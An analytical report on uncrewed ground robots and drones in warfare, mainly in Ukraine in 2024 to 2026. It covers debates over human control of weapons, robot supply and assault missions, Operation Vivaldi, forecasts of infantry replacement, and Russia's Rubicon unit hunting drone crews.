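# Human roles on autonomous defence platforms: will people stay in a second row behind machines?

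## What does it mean to put people in a second row behind machines?

An autonomous defence platform is a military vehicle, aircraft or vessel that carries sensors, supplies or weapons with nobody aboard and does at least part of its work without a person steering it. For about twenty years, air forces have used drones to scout enemy positions and drop bombs that pilots used to drop in person. Armies now want uncrewed ground vehicles, also called ground robots, and the war in Ukraine has sped up their efforts. A person steers these vehicles remotely, or they drive partly by themselves. At the Eurosatory arms fair near Paris in June 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Panzer ohne Personal*, the Estonian firm Milrem Robotics showed one that is two and a half metres long. Germany's Renk and Finland's Patria showed a tracked concept vehicle that weighs ten tonnes and can carry up to ten more.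 Manufacturers offer such machines for clearing mines, bringing up supplies and fetching the wounded, and some carry guns or rocket launchers.

Generals, ministers and manufacturers increasingly share the expectation that armies will send machines to meet the enemy first, while people operate, supervise or follow them from a second row behind.

Armin Papperger, head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, gave the industry's version that June. He expects a mix of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, so that an army risks equipment rather than lives, as wallstreet-online's *Rheinmetall-Chef zieht die rote Linie* reported. In every system Rheinmetall makes, a human takes the final decision to fire, he told the news agency dpa in remarks that Kurier's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* carried. He said that leaving this decision to AI is already technically possible, but that neither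 the company nor its NATO customers want it. He worries about an enemy army that does, and proposes worldwide rules like those for nuclear weapons.

The US Army's slogan for putting machines ahead of soldiers is "No blood for first contact." First contact is the moment when a unit and its enemy find each other and the shooting starts, and the soldiers in front have traditionally been most at risk. In *Human-Machine Integration*, Young and Winstead (2025) describe the layout that Young's experimental infantry company tried, with a forward line of drones, then one of ground robots, then one of troops. Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Judy, an officer in the programme, described the goal as having "machines, not soldiers, make first contact with the enemy" in Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army wants its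 first such platoons by 2027.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, goes further. In September 2026 he launched the Army of Robots, an initiative to "make robots fight instead of people", Tech.eu reported. Sensors would detect a threat, and robots would enter the dangerous area to lay and clear mines, evacuate casualties, defend positions and strike targets. Fedorov now works in the private sector and is setting up a fund to invest in battlefield robotics, among other things. Like Papperger, he has a commercial interest in the field, so both forecasts also serve as advertising.

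### Place, decision and headcount

These three statements sound alike but are about different things. The Army's slogan is about where people are when the shooting starts, Papperger's assurance is about who decides to shoot, and Fedorov's aim, taken literally, is about how many soldiers a country has to send. They are easy to confuse, and a reader may mistake a promise about safety for a promise about control.

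How close people are to danger and whether they decide when to fire are separate questions. In Industriemagazin's interview *Politologe Sauer*, Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich who has worked on autonomous weapons for many years, describes a frigate on the high seas with nine anti-ship missiles closing in fast. Nobody aboard can respond by hand in time, so Sauer says the ship's defences should fire on their own. The crew is at the front, in the path of the missiles, but the machine decides when to fire. By contrast, a pilot who steers an armed drone from another continent is far from danger and controls every shot.

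How many people an army needs is a separate question. Two retired US Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, cannot use robots in large numbers if every vehicle needs a soldier to control it continuously. In the progression they describe in Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), soldiers first operate single machines, later supervise several, then coordinate mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and eventually command autonomous formations much as officers command units now. The number of soldiers needed depends partly on the supervision ratio, the number of machines one person can look after at the same time. At a ratio of one, a robot moves a soldier to a different place but does not free that soldier for anything else.

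### In, on and out of the loop

Remote control means that a person steers the machine continuously over a radio, cable or internet link. Autonomy means that the machine carries out a function without a person's input at that moment. The same robot can drive itself around trees while a soldier controls its weapon. The label "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the function. In most current systems, according to The Cipher Brief, software handles the last stretch of flight to the target, navigation when the enemy jams radio signals, or collision avoidance, but does not pick the target. Rowland and Hester write that most ground robots in Ukraine are still remotely controlled or have only limited autonomy.

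Three common terms describe the human role in the use of force. With a human in the loop, the weapon can attack only after a person has authorised that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and attacks by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes once the weapon is operating. Ukraine's Octopus, a drone that intercepts Russian drones, needs no approval for each kill, and The Cipher Brief treats it as supervised autonomy, meaning a human is on the loop.

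Sauer thinks "human in the loop" is too crude a test, because a person can press a button without knowing what it will do. Sauer prefers to demand meaningful human control, which means that the person understands the situation well enough to predict the weapon's behaviour, can influence that behaviour if necessary, and therefore bears responsibility for the weapon's use.

### One robot, controlled in three ways

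A small tracked robot with a machine gun on a motorised mount could watch a road near the front under different control arrangements, with the same weapon and task in each.

Suppose first that soldiers steer the ground robot by joystick from a nearby cellar, watching its camera feed. The enemy's first burst hits the machine instead of a gunner, which is what "no blood for first contact" promises. But Young and Winstead found that ground robots had a limited range unless a drone overhead relayed the signal, so the cellar has to be close, and Russian drone units deliberately search for such places. The decision to fire hardly changes, because a soldier still identifies the target, aims and shoots, though through a camera with a narrower view than a gunner in a trench would have.

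Putting people behind machines may not reduce the headcount at all. In Young and Winstead's experimental platoon, nine soldiers ran three robots with machine guns. One soldier drove each robot, and another led the team and operated the gun. Two more soldiers steered robot dogs for reconnaissance, and a sergeant led the section. An ordinary machine-gun team also needs roughly two people per gun.

Most of the drones and guns at the front cannot reach a soldier 100 kilometres away, though missiles can. At that distance, the robot drives to its post along a plotted route, its software marks possible targets in the picture, and the soldier approves or rejects each one. Some interceptor drones already work much like this. Sonnewald writes in *Wie Künstliche Intelligenz das Gefechtsfeld verändert* that with those of the Munich start-up Tytan Technologies, the soldier only has to launch the drone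 and, at the end, approve the target that the AI proposes. The human is still in the loop, since nothing fires without approval. But the soldier judges only what the software has selected, which may leave out real targets or include a farmer marked as a target by mistake. Tytan's chief executive, Balász Nagy, says that the human has to be able to check the decision and make it independently. Whether that is possible depends on how good the picture is and how many seconds the soldier has to look at it.

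One person might serve several robots this way, provided that they do not all raise an alarm at once. But people still have to work at the robot itself. Ukrainian armed robots that held front-line positions in late 2025 needed reloading every 48 hours, and someone has to fix a jammed gun or a track that comes off by hand. The soldier at the screen has moved 100 kilometres back, while the people who bring ammunition and spare parts have moved much less, if at all. Descriptions of a single second row tend to leave these people out.

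In the remaining arrangement, a soldier marks a stretch of road, specifies what kind of target the robot may attack and for how long, and leaves. The robot then needs no radio link, so the enemy has no signal to jam or trace back to an operator, and the soldier can be anywhere. Nobody has to attend to the robot while it is on watch, and one planner could set out dozens, although ammunition crews are still needed.

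The soldier still makes a decision, but hours earlier and about a category of targets instead of a particular person. In inSüdthüringen's *Panzer ohne Personal*, Marius Pletsch of the German Peace Society, a pacifist organisation, warns that a robot could fail to recognise that an enemy soldier is trying to surrender, and shoot. Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine whose company builds humanoid robots, replies to such worries in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that weapons of this sort are old. He argues that a landmine kills whoever touches it, friend or enemy, and that AI can only make better choices than that. If the soldier stays to monitor a screen with a stop button, the human is on the loop, but this works only if the radio link holds and somebody is awake.

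Marxsen (2026) points out in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that no treaty forbids removing the soldier altogether. According to Eckert (2026) in *Autonome Waffen*, the German government considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle.

Distance and delegation also combine in other ways. Someone could steer the gun by stick from 100 kilometres away over the internet, or set an area for it from inside the cellar. As minister, Fedorov first wanted operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, which would change only where they sit, but his ultimate objective was full drone autonomy, which would change who decides.

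### Why armies want it

Almost every speech mentions saving soldiers. General James Rainey, then head of the US Army Futures Command, which designs the future force, said in 2023 that it would be shameful to send a human to make first contact with the enemy again when technology can avoid it. A NATO body argued in a 2025 report that arming ground robots for high-risk situations would protect soldiers by taking them out of the dangerous area. Remote control is enough for this purpose if the link has enough range. Pletsch accepts that robots can usefully recover the wounded and clear mines, but suspects that companies publicise these uses to calm public debate, while their real interest, and that of the military, is in arming the vehicles.

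The shortage of recruits is another reason to automate. Renk manager Michael Masur calls automation an obvious step given how short of personnel NATO armies are. Ukraine's shortage is far worse. On taking office as defence minister, Fedorov disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men were evading mobilisation. The Cipher Brief puts Ukrainian front-line units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, with some as low as 30. An army loses fewer people operating a robot with a crew of two than holding a trench, but robots will not make up for the shortage unless each person supervises well over one robot on average.

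Speed is a different sort of motive because it is a reason to remove the person who approves a strike. Once software has cut the rest of the process to minutes, that approval is the slowest part left. In a US-led exercise in Morocco in 2026, a strike decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes with AI-driven software, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). A human approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire, but Leonguerrero added that systems that save more time by leaving that human out already exist.

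An army that sends machines forward to absorb the first shots must also be able to afford losing them. Rainey told a defence conference in March 2025 that the robots the Army needs have to be either "expensive and exquisite" or "cheap and mass", and that it should avoid spending most of its money on the 80 per cent in between (Defense One, *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers*, 2025). One-way attack drones cost as little as 400 dollars, and Ukraine allocated 2.8 billion dollars in 2025 to buy millions of them. Using that many drones takes either a great many operators or much more autonomy, so staffing costs can offset the savings on hardware.

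### What the proponents and critics expect

The most common position is that people will stay, but behind the machines. Papperger holds this view, and so does the US Army, which says that machines will not replace humans but that the right combination of the two makes units better. Rainey told a summit at Fort Moore that "no robot will ever exercise the art of command" (U.S. Army, *Fort Moore hosts Human Machine Integration Summit*, 2023).

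Others, most clearly Fedorov, expect people to leave the battlefield eventually, or at least want to work towards it. Sarah Pearson of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to send machines "in the place of manpower in so many ways". That wording leaves open how far machines would replace people.

A third group answers that nothing replaces infantry, because somebody has to enter the village, search the houses and hold the ground afterwards. Even in the US Army's robot-first layout, as Young described it at Fort Moore, drones sense and robots engage before troops come in to "finish the fight". Papperger makes a related argument for crewed armour in *Wie die Bundeswehr ihre Panzer „kriegstüchtig“ macht*, an article in the right-wing German weekly Junge Freiheit. He says only tanks can take and hold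 ground, though his company, Rheinmetall, builds tanks as well as robots.

In a report by Sonnewald in *KI und Krieg*, Sauer warns that if development continues unchecked, humans will at some point become the bottleneck and pressure will grow to remove them from the chain of decisions. Marc Wietfeld, a former German soldier who founded the robot maker ARX Robotics, thinks the same development offers troops better protection. For now, the Bundeswehr requires a person to authorise every use of a weapon.

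## What do machines already do in front of soldiers in Ukraine?

The machines mostly carry things. In October 2026 Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 supply and evacuation missions, according to defence ministry figures in Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The January total was 7,511. The robots completed about 24,500 missions in the first quarter and about 171,000 in the first ten months. Bidochko (2026) calculates in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that the year's count had passed 100,000 by 20 August, or one mission every three and a half minutes. The rate in October was higher, at one every minute and a half.

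These totals leave out failures. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points that buy them equipment, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). This gives them good reason to log every success, but a robot that a mine destroys on the way out is presumably never counted. The ministry has also published a larger figure of nearly 168,000 ground-robot supply missions between March and the end of September, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026), compared with about 124,000 in the monthly series. The larger figure may include unverified reports. Flying drones made more than 1.02 million supply trips in the same period, about six for every ground-robot trip.

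Few of the ground robots shoot. The ministry's series has 9,072 missions for March, and they are supply and evacuation runs, though Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* (April 2026) attributed more than 9,000 missions that month to robots with explosives, machine guns or rockets. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, Bidochko writes, about 19 of every 20 robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent are combat. The combat share elsewhere is probably no higher, because that brigade has its own ground-robot battalion and uses armed robots more than almost any other. If 2 per cent held for the whole army, October would have seen some 600 or 700 armed missions along a front of about 1,200 kilometres.

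### How a supply run works

Lorries take ammunition, water, food, batteries and building material to distribution points in the rear. Before robots were introduced, soldiers took the supplies forward from there by pickup, then by all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, and finally on their backs. Each transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian reconnaissance another pattern to spot. The last stretch crosses the kill zone, the strip on both sides of the front where drones make almost any movement deadly. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

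Soldiers load the robot at the last point that a crewed vehicle can reach with tolerable risk, and an operator further back drives it from there by remote control. The operator sees the terrain through a camera mounted low on the vehicle, and a reconnaissance drone overhead shows what lies beyond the next rise, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes. The link runs over satellite, radio or a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the robot. Russian jamming can cut the wireless links, SpaceX can limit the bandwidth of its Starlink satellites, and the cable can snag on trees and stones and snap. Crews therefore fit several links to one robot, according to Axe's *Роботи замість піхоти* (2026).

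At the position, soldiers unload the robot and put any casualty aboard for the trip back. These trips are slow. The Lowy Institute reports that one unit used a single Termit robot for 18 trips in a month, and that the robot spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip.

The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes in January 2026. Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine's Drone Force hits 77,000 enemy targets in October* reported a figure from Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, of nearly 300 tonnes delivered by robots to the whole army in October 2025. By January one brigade was moving as much. According to the Lowy Institute, soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would have needed 10,000 trips to move the 200 tonnes that the brigade's robots delivered in one month. A colonel puts the robots' share of the brigade's front-line logistics at 70 per cent,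 and the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment reports that robots make up to 90 per cent of its deliveries.

Losses are also heavy. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions the robots fail to arrive four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough ground. In the best-known rescue, the Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch a wounded soldier who had been stuck near their positions for 33 days. The seventh covered 64 kilometres in almost six hours and brought him back. A drone dropped a munition on it during the return, but an armoured capsule protected him, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie*. In March 2026 a Bizon robot fetched a casualty near Pokrovsk by a route that commanders thought too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. It drove about 12 kilometres each way in over 12 hours. An FPV drone (a small aircraft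 that its pilot steers using its onboard camera, usually into the target) hit the robot, which also briefly lost its link, but the soldier survived.

Bidochko argues that losing six robots is not a disaster when weighed against the number of rescuers who would have died on the same ground. That seems right, although armies publicise successful rescues, and nobody has published how many casualties waited for a robot that never came. Using robots also spares only the carriers and stretcher-bearers, while the soldiers who unload at the far end remain in danger.

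### Attacks without infantry, 2024 to summer 2026

In the first widely known attack of this kind, in December 2024, Khartiia, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, sent dozens of ground robots and drones in place of infantry against Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. Some vehicles carried machine guns and others laid or cleared mines, while FPV drones supported them from the air. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that the machines destroyed the positions, and the brigade's spokesman confirmed the operation but gave no date. Both accounts rely on the Ukrainian side, and the reported result falls short of capturing the positions. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, calls the attack a prominent early experiment (Ryan, 2026) and cautions that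 the vehicles still needed human operators, so it was uncrewed but hardly autonomous.

In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region surrendered after an attack by remotely steered robots. Several small wagons, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives, drove across a valley towards the soldiers' trench. Their operators were under the command of Mykola Zinkevych, a junior lieutenant in the Third Army Corps. A drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, one robot drove in and blew up, and the rest held back while their operators watched through the cameras. A piece of cardboard with a message of surrender then appeared above the trench, and the two soldiers walked over to the Ukrainian lines. The attack is better documented than most because it is on video, but the Ukrainian military made and released the video.

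Late in 2025 the same corps announced that a single robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. "Only the UGV system was present at the position," Zinkevych said, as quoted in Kirichenko (2026), *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. An operator controlled the robot remotely, and it was serviced every 48 hours, so people must have worked on it about twenty times. Holding ground is harder to film, and only the Ukrainian army vouches for the episode. It is also hard to know whether the position was quiet or contested, which would make very different demands on the robot.

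In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had, for the first time in the war, captured a position and taken prisoners using only uncrewed platforms, as Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* recalls. Deccan Herald connects his claim with Zinkevych's attack of the previous summer, so the announcement probably describes that attack rather than a second success. Zelensky made the claim around the release of a polished video, when he hoped to sell Ukrainian systems abroad or swap them for weapons. Claims to be first are common in this field. The Lowy Institute says that three Russians who surrendered to a robot near Lyman in January 2026 were probably the first soldiers ever to surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, but this overlooks the two with the cardboard sign.

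Other units also attacked with robots in 2026. In May the 100th Mechanised Brigade used three, one of which drew attention while another brought 300 kilograms of explosives to a Russian shelter, according to 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. In July soldiers of the 33rd Assault Regiment used robots with heavy machine guns, with FPV and reconnaissance drones overhead. They said that Russian troops reported machine-gun fire over the radio without realising that robots were firing, and that every robot came back. This account has some support from the Russian side, as Russia's defence ministry also reported two armed Ukrainian robots attacking in the Orikhiv sector of the Zaporizhzhia region.

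The same month, the 123rd Brigade used an uncrewed boat to land a robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it fired its machine gun at Russian positions. No soldiers crossed the water for this landing, whereas commandos had gone ashore there two years earlier.

### Operation Vivaldi

All of these were small actions. In Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive north of Lyman in the Donetsk region, robots went ahead of a corps for the first time. The Third Army Corps began it in secret in the spring, announced it in September and declared it over on 14 October. Știrile ProTV's *Ucraina a anunțat că a recuperat 176 de kilometri pătrați* gives May as the starting month, and Axe gives March.

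An assault generally began with electronic jamming and air defence, which blocked much of Russian drone pilots' view. Artillery and drones then hit command posts, supply routes, river crossings, communication centres and reserves. Heavy bomber drones picked up ground robots full of explosives and dropped them as far as ten kilometres behind the Russian lines, as RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) describes. The corps aimed some of the robots at Russian drones and their operators. Flying the robots in solved an old problem, since an FPV drone or a mine usually stops them while they are crossing open fields.

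On the ground, other robots cleared 30 kilometres of routes near Shandryholove. The hardest section took two nights, while two companies of sappers would have needed a week, by the 3rd Army Corps' own estimate in Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*. No sapper was hurt. To attack fortifications, the corps turned old Soviet BTR-60 armoured carriers into remote-controlled bombs. Operators from NC13, its ground-robot assault company, also fired grenade launchers from smaller robots at Russian positions, then drove the robots in and detonated them.

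Infantry followed in small groups. Drones attacked the dugouts that were too dangerous for soldiers to enter first, and then soldiers went in. Supply robots came behind them and made about 15,700 trips in the operation, delivering around 3,300 tonnes, or a little over 200 kilograms a trip.

The people who steered NC13's robots sat in a command centre in the Kharkiv region. Reuters reporters who visited in 2026 saw them watching black-and-white video feeds, holding controllers and talking over the chat platform Discord as they raked a tree line with machine-gun fire. The reporters compared the place to a gaming club in their report, which The Jerusalem Post published as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

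Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commanded the corps and has since taken over the Centre Grouping of Forces, claimed that the operation regained 277 square kilometres, killed or wounded more than 8,000 Russians and took 270 prisoners. He put Ukraine's casualties at one-seventh of Russia's, according to Censor.NET's *Third Army Corps completes Operation "Vivaldi"*. A Ukrainian veteran quoted by Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine suffered 10 times fewer casualties than Russia in Vivaldi counteroffensive*, claims a ratio of more than ten to one for the assault troops. Attackers usually expect to lose more people than defenders, so either ratio would be remarkable. Both come from the Ukrainian side, and nobody independent has checked them. The territorial claim has better support, because open-source analysts who track the front also recorded changes there, as UA.News' *Ukraine says it regained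 277 km² during Operation Vivaldi* notes.

By Biletskyi's figures, more than 1,100 Ukrainian soldiers (one-seventh of 8,000) were killed or wounded, most of them wounded, in the operation that has become the showcase for sending machines first. Drones and robots always went ahead of the infantry, he said, but the infantry still had to follow and took casualties.

It is also difficult to say how much the ground robots contributed. Biletskyi says the Russians expected the main attack from another direction. The corps also had jamming, a secure satellite link and well-trained infantry. Its commanders admit that the operation would be hard to repeat because so many systems had to be coordinated. Christopher Tuck, an analyst at King's College London, called the outcome a limited success whose effect was local, though it did spoil one Russian attempt to get around the fortress cities of Donetsk.

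Ground robots seem to have had a smaller role in another offensive. In early December 2026 Ukraine's Air Assault Forces revealed Operation Whale, ten months of attacks where the Dnipropetrovsk, Donetsk and Zaporizhzhia regions meet. In N1's *Zapovjednik Apostol* (2026), their commander, Oleh Apostol, claimed gains of 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements, and said that drones led the attacks and infantry followed. His forces counted more than 700,000 drone flights and a little over 5,000 supply missions by ground robots. Whale covered three times Vivaldi's territory with a third as many robot trips, but terrain, length and opposition all differed, so the comparison proves little by itself. Still, it suggests that the machines going first were mostly flying drones, and that ground robots are so far a valuable addition to them.

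### The 28 robots that did not get through

Two weeks after Vivaldi ended, the largest robot assault on record apparently failed. At the start of November, a pro-Russian blogger circulated footage of FPV drones attacking Ukrainian ground robots. A Russian military channel then listed 28 machines. Eighteen carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate in the Russian trenches. The channel said the machines belonged to the Third Army Corps and claimed that Russian reconnaissance had spotted them and drones had beaten them back.

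Nearly all information about the action comes from Russian sources. As of 6 November, Defence24 had found no public confirmation from the Ukrainian command, and said it was unclear where the attack happened and whether infantry or Ukrainian drones took part. 24 Kanal puts it near the Chornyi Zherebets river and says no infantry were involved. Axe puts it near Druzheliubivka in the Kharkiv region, on or shortly before 30 October. He calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The footage shows FPV drones hitting robots on their way to the Russian positions, but not whether any robot came close enough to open fire. The claim that all 28 were destroyed comes from the Russian side.

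Russian sources also said the column had no air cover. If so, the failure is consistent with Vivaldi, where the robots moved under jamming and after heavy strikes on the people who might have stopped them. Without that protection, twenty-eight slow vehicles in daylight were targets for the same cheap FPV drones that had driven crewed vehicles off these roads.

Axe is more hopeful for Ukraine. Some models cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the next 28 may get through. He is right that an army can bear such a defeat. With 28 crewed armoured vehicles, the same footage would have shown dozens of deaths. But losing inexpensive robots helps only if a later wave takes the position, and then somebody has to occupy it.

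### Why soldiers still have to arrive

Deccan Herald reports that most robots in captured trenches last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the Russians find and destroy them. It adds that machines rarely clear a trench, and that when they do, soldiers must then go in to hold it or at least change the batteries. The robot that held a position for 45 days lasted longer because people kept returning to it.

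Holding a trench also means watching its whole length, including the bends that a knee-high camera cannot see round, and repairing walls after shells hit them. Even surrender needs a person at some point, because a robot cannot search a prisoner for a grenade. The two Russians who surrendered in summer 2025 walked to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers received them.

Ground robots do worse in buildings. They struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a house or a trench as an infantry team can, Reuters concluded after visiting NC13. A door, a staircase or a heap of rubble can stop a wheeled vehicle, so a defender upstairs can simply wait. A robot can blow up the building, but this may also kill other people inside and destroy its contents. Changing how trenches are built may ease some of the difficulty. Tonya Levchuk, whose foundation supports Ukraine, told the Lowy Institute that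 trenches will have to be wider and smoother, with better overhead protection, so that robots can move through them. Ukraine can build its own trenches this way, but it cannot control how Russia builds its trenches.

### Can robots replace infantry?

Kirichenko argues that machines cannot replace soldiers, because somebody still has to search houses and hold ground, in defence as well as in attack. When small groups of Russians slip between Ukrainian positions and into a town, soldiers have to go in after them. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former Ukrainian commander-in-chief, says robots already take people off the front line and reduce casualties, but current technology cannot replace humans at scale. Ryan reads Vivaldi in the same way. He thinks the corps fitted robots into combined-arms warfare, the old method of using infantry, armour, artillery and engineers together, rather than replacing it.

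Biletskyi says infantry now performs only 10 per cent of the tasks it did before drones became widespread, because machines have taken over carrying, scouting, mining and much of the shooting. The figure is his own and seems more like an impression than a measurement. In HotNews.ro's *Ucraina pregătește o nouă revoluție tehnologică pentru forțele sale* (2026), he says infantry survives as a specialised elite for the complex jobs that machines cannot yet do. Axe adds that Ukraine will bet on robots, however imperfect, because it struggles to find enough soldiers for its 150 or so line brigades.

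Biletskyi and Kirichenko disagree about how many infantrymen are enough. Biletskyi does not claim that infantry will disappear, and Kirichenko does not deny that robots save lives. Kirichenko's examples show that some tasks need people, which Biletskyi grants, but not that those tasks need as many people as are now in the trenches. If one robot and a service crew can really watch a position that used to take a squad, most of the squad can leave, and a few soldiers can wait further back for the cases that need them.

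That reply works in theory, and better on a quiet stretch of the front than a busy one. An army cannot know in advance which of a hundred thinly held positions the Russians will enter next, and soldiers in reserve have to cross the kill zone to get there, which the robots were supposed to spare them. The elite would also be left with the worst jobs. So Biletskyi is probably right that the number of soldiers can fall and wrong to speak as if this followed from the number of tasks, because ten per cent of the tasks could easily require half of the people.

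### Biletskyi's forecast at the end of 2026

In March 2026 he said that if the army pursued technological innovation, up to 30 per cent of infantrymen could leave the line of contact that year and up to 80 per cent in the near future. In April he told students that he had set his own corps a target of a third, that a systematic approach might replace up to half, and that nobody was yet talking about full replacement, according to Glavred's *Забрать треть пехоты с фронта*. By June the corps' Maksym Zhorin gave autumn as the deadline, in 24 Kanal's *НРК к осени должны заменить 30% людей на фронте* (2026). In September the deadline was the end of the year.

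Ground robots arrived roughly on the schedule his prediction required. Their missions more than quadrupled between January and October, Fedorov had spoken as minister of 25,000 new ground robots in the first half of the year, and the corps fought a whole offensive with robots in front. But he had predicted a number of people, which missions and tonnes do not measure. The corps' published results cover square kilometres, prisoners, mines and cargo, but do not include a count of infantry on the line before and after.

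The army as a whole had almost certainly not moved 30 per cent of its infantry out of their positions by December, since in November it was still studying how robots might hold those positions. That month Oleksandr Musiienko, a military analyst who is also serving, said that the army was working out how many soldiers each sector needs and what it could hand over to machines. In 24 Kanal's *Вместо штурмовиков*, he listed robots that hold positions, fetch their own ammunition and reload among the possible solutions. He too thinks that technology cannot replace infantry completely.

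Novynarnia's *Штурмовим полкам обмежили "безлімітне" поповнення* (2026) reports that on 6 December the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters that infantry remained necessary, but that ground robots, vehicles and drones should do the job wherever possible. He also disclosed that since July, after heavy losses in the assault regiments, the command had stopped what he called the boundless flow of replacements to them. So for half of the year in which robots were to relieve the infantry, some units had been losing soldiers at a rate that their own commander considered indefensible. He credited the later fall in casualties to new commanders and to checks on how the regiments worked, though he also praised one regiment that had kept its losses minimal and cited cases where equipment had done the job instead of people.

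Biletskyi's own corps may have come closer, and it is the most likely place for the forecast to come true. But a lower headcount there would not by itself show that robots had taken over fighting positions. If the corps counts the soldiers who used to carry supplies forward on foot, robots could have replaced a large share of its front-line soldiers without holding any trenches. The corps' brigades were also below full strength when Zhorin set the autumn deadline, so if a position has six soldiers where it used to have nine, the cause could be either robots or a shortage of troops.

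## Are the people behind the machines safe?

The soldiers who steer Ukraine's drones and ground robots mostly work from cellars and dugouts some kilometres behind the infantry, where bullets rarely reach them but drones still can. Since 2024 Russia has had an organisation that specialises in hunting these crews, the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies. Most people in the second row are therefore only partly protected. Pilots who work hundreds of kilometres away are much better protected, but most crews do not work that way yet.

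### How Rubicon finds drone crews

Russia's defence ministry founded Rubicon on 2 August 2024, according to *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (Sokolov, 2026). It first made its name in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukrainian troops had seized that month. Its drones attacked the supply routes to the town of Sudzha so persistently that Rob Lee, a former US Marine officer at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calls it a key reason why Russia regained the region in early 2025. Yuri Fedorenko, commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, says Rubicon's two main tasks are to disrupt supplies and attack drone pilots, according to BB.LV's *Russia has triumphed in a key battle* (2025).

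A crew that steers a drone by radio has to transmit, which gives away its position. According to Forces News, one of Rubicon's biggest jobs is intercepting operators' signals and then hunting down their positions. The drone's video feed can also help the hunters. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy (2026) cites a Ukrainian specialist who said that anyone could watch the video from older analogue links by tuning a portable receiver to the right frequency. Newer digital links hop between frequencies, which makes this much harder.

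Crews that transmit carefully still leave traces. Antennas show above the trees, drones take off repeatedly from the same spot, and vehicles bring batteries and explosives. A single careless movement can reveal a hideout, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Russian forces then attack the position with artillery, FPV drones or aerial bombs.

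Rubicon can also put a crew out of action without hitting anyone, by destroying the antennas and Starlink terminals that connect the crew to its drones. A battalion commander in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told CNN that after Rubicon arrived near Kostiantynivka in 2025, his unit lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week.

Rubicon largely bypasses the infantry and attacks the people behind it, but reports differ on how far back it strikes. Aktuálně.cz says that it kills operators up to ten kilometres behind the line, while Ukrainian officers told The Wall Street Journal that its targets are usually at least 19 kilometres back. The second figure may refer more to lorries and depots.

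The most alarming figure on the hunt for drone operators comes from a single report. Lee told RFE/RL that in one location a Ukrainian brigade had reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week (*Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*). Others, including The Cipher Brief, have since repeated the figure, but nobody has named the brigade or said how many operators it had or how many of them died, and "up to" makes 70 per cent an upper limit. The report is good evidence that a second row can collapse within days, but not that crews usually suffer such losses.

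Drivers are in danger as well. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on radio warfare, cited data in 2025 from a medical facility near Pokrovsk, where FPV drone attacks along roads caused 70 per cent of the injuries among soldiers and civilians. This figure, too, comes from a single facility, which he did not name.

### Rubicon's statistics and the case for killing pilots first

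Rubicon publishes videos of its strikes, and pro-Russian volunteers collect them on a website called LostArmour. Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reports that the monthly number rose from 31 in January 2025 to 2,246 in November, though the newspaper could not verify each strike. A New York Times analysis found 97 per cent of LostArmour's entries accurate, although the site leaves out Russia's own losses. A video can also show a real hit without showing how much damage it did.

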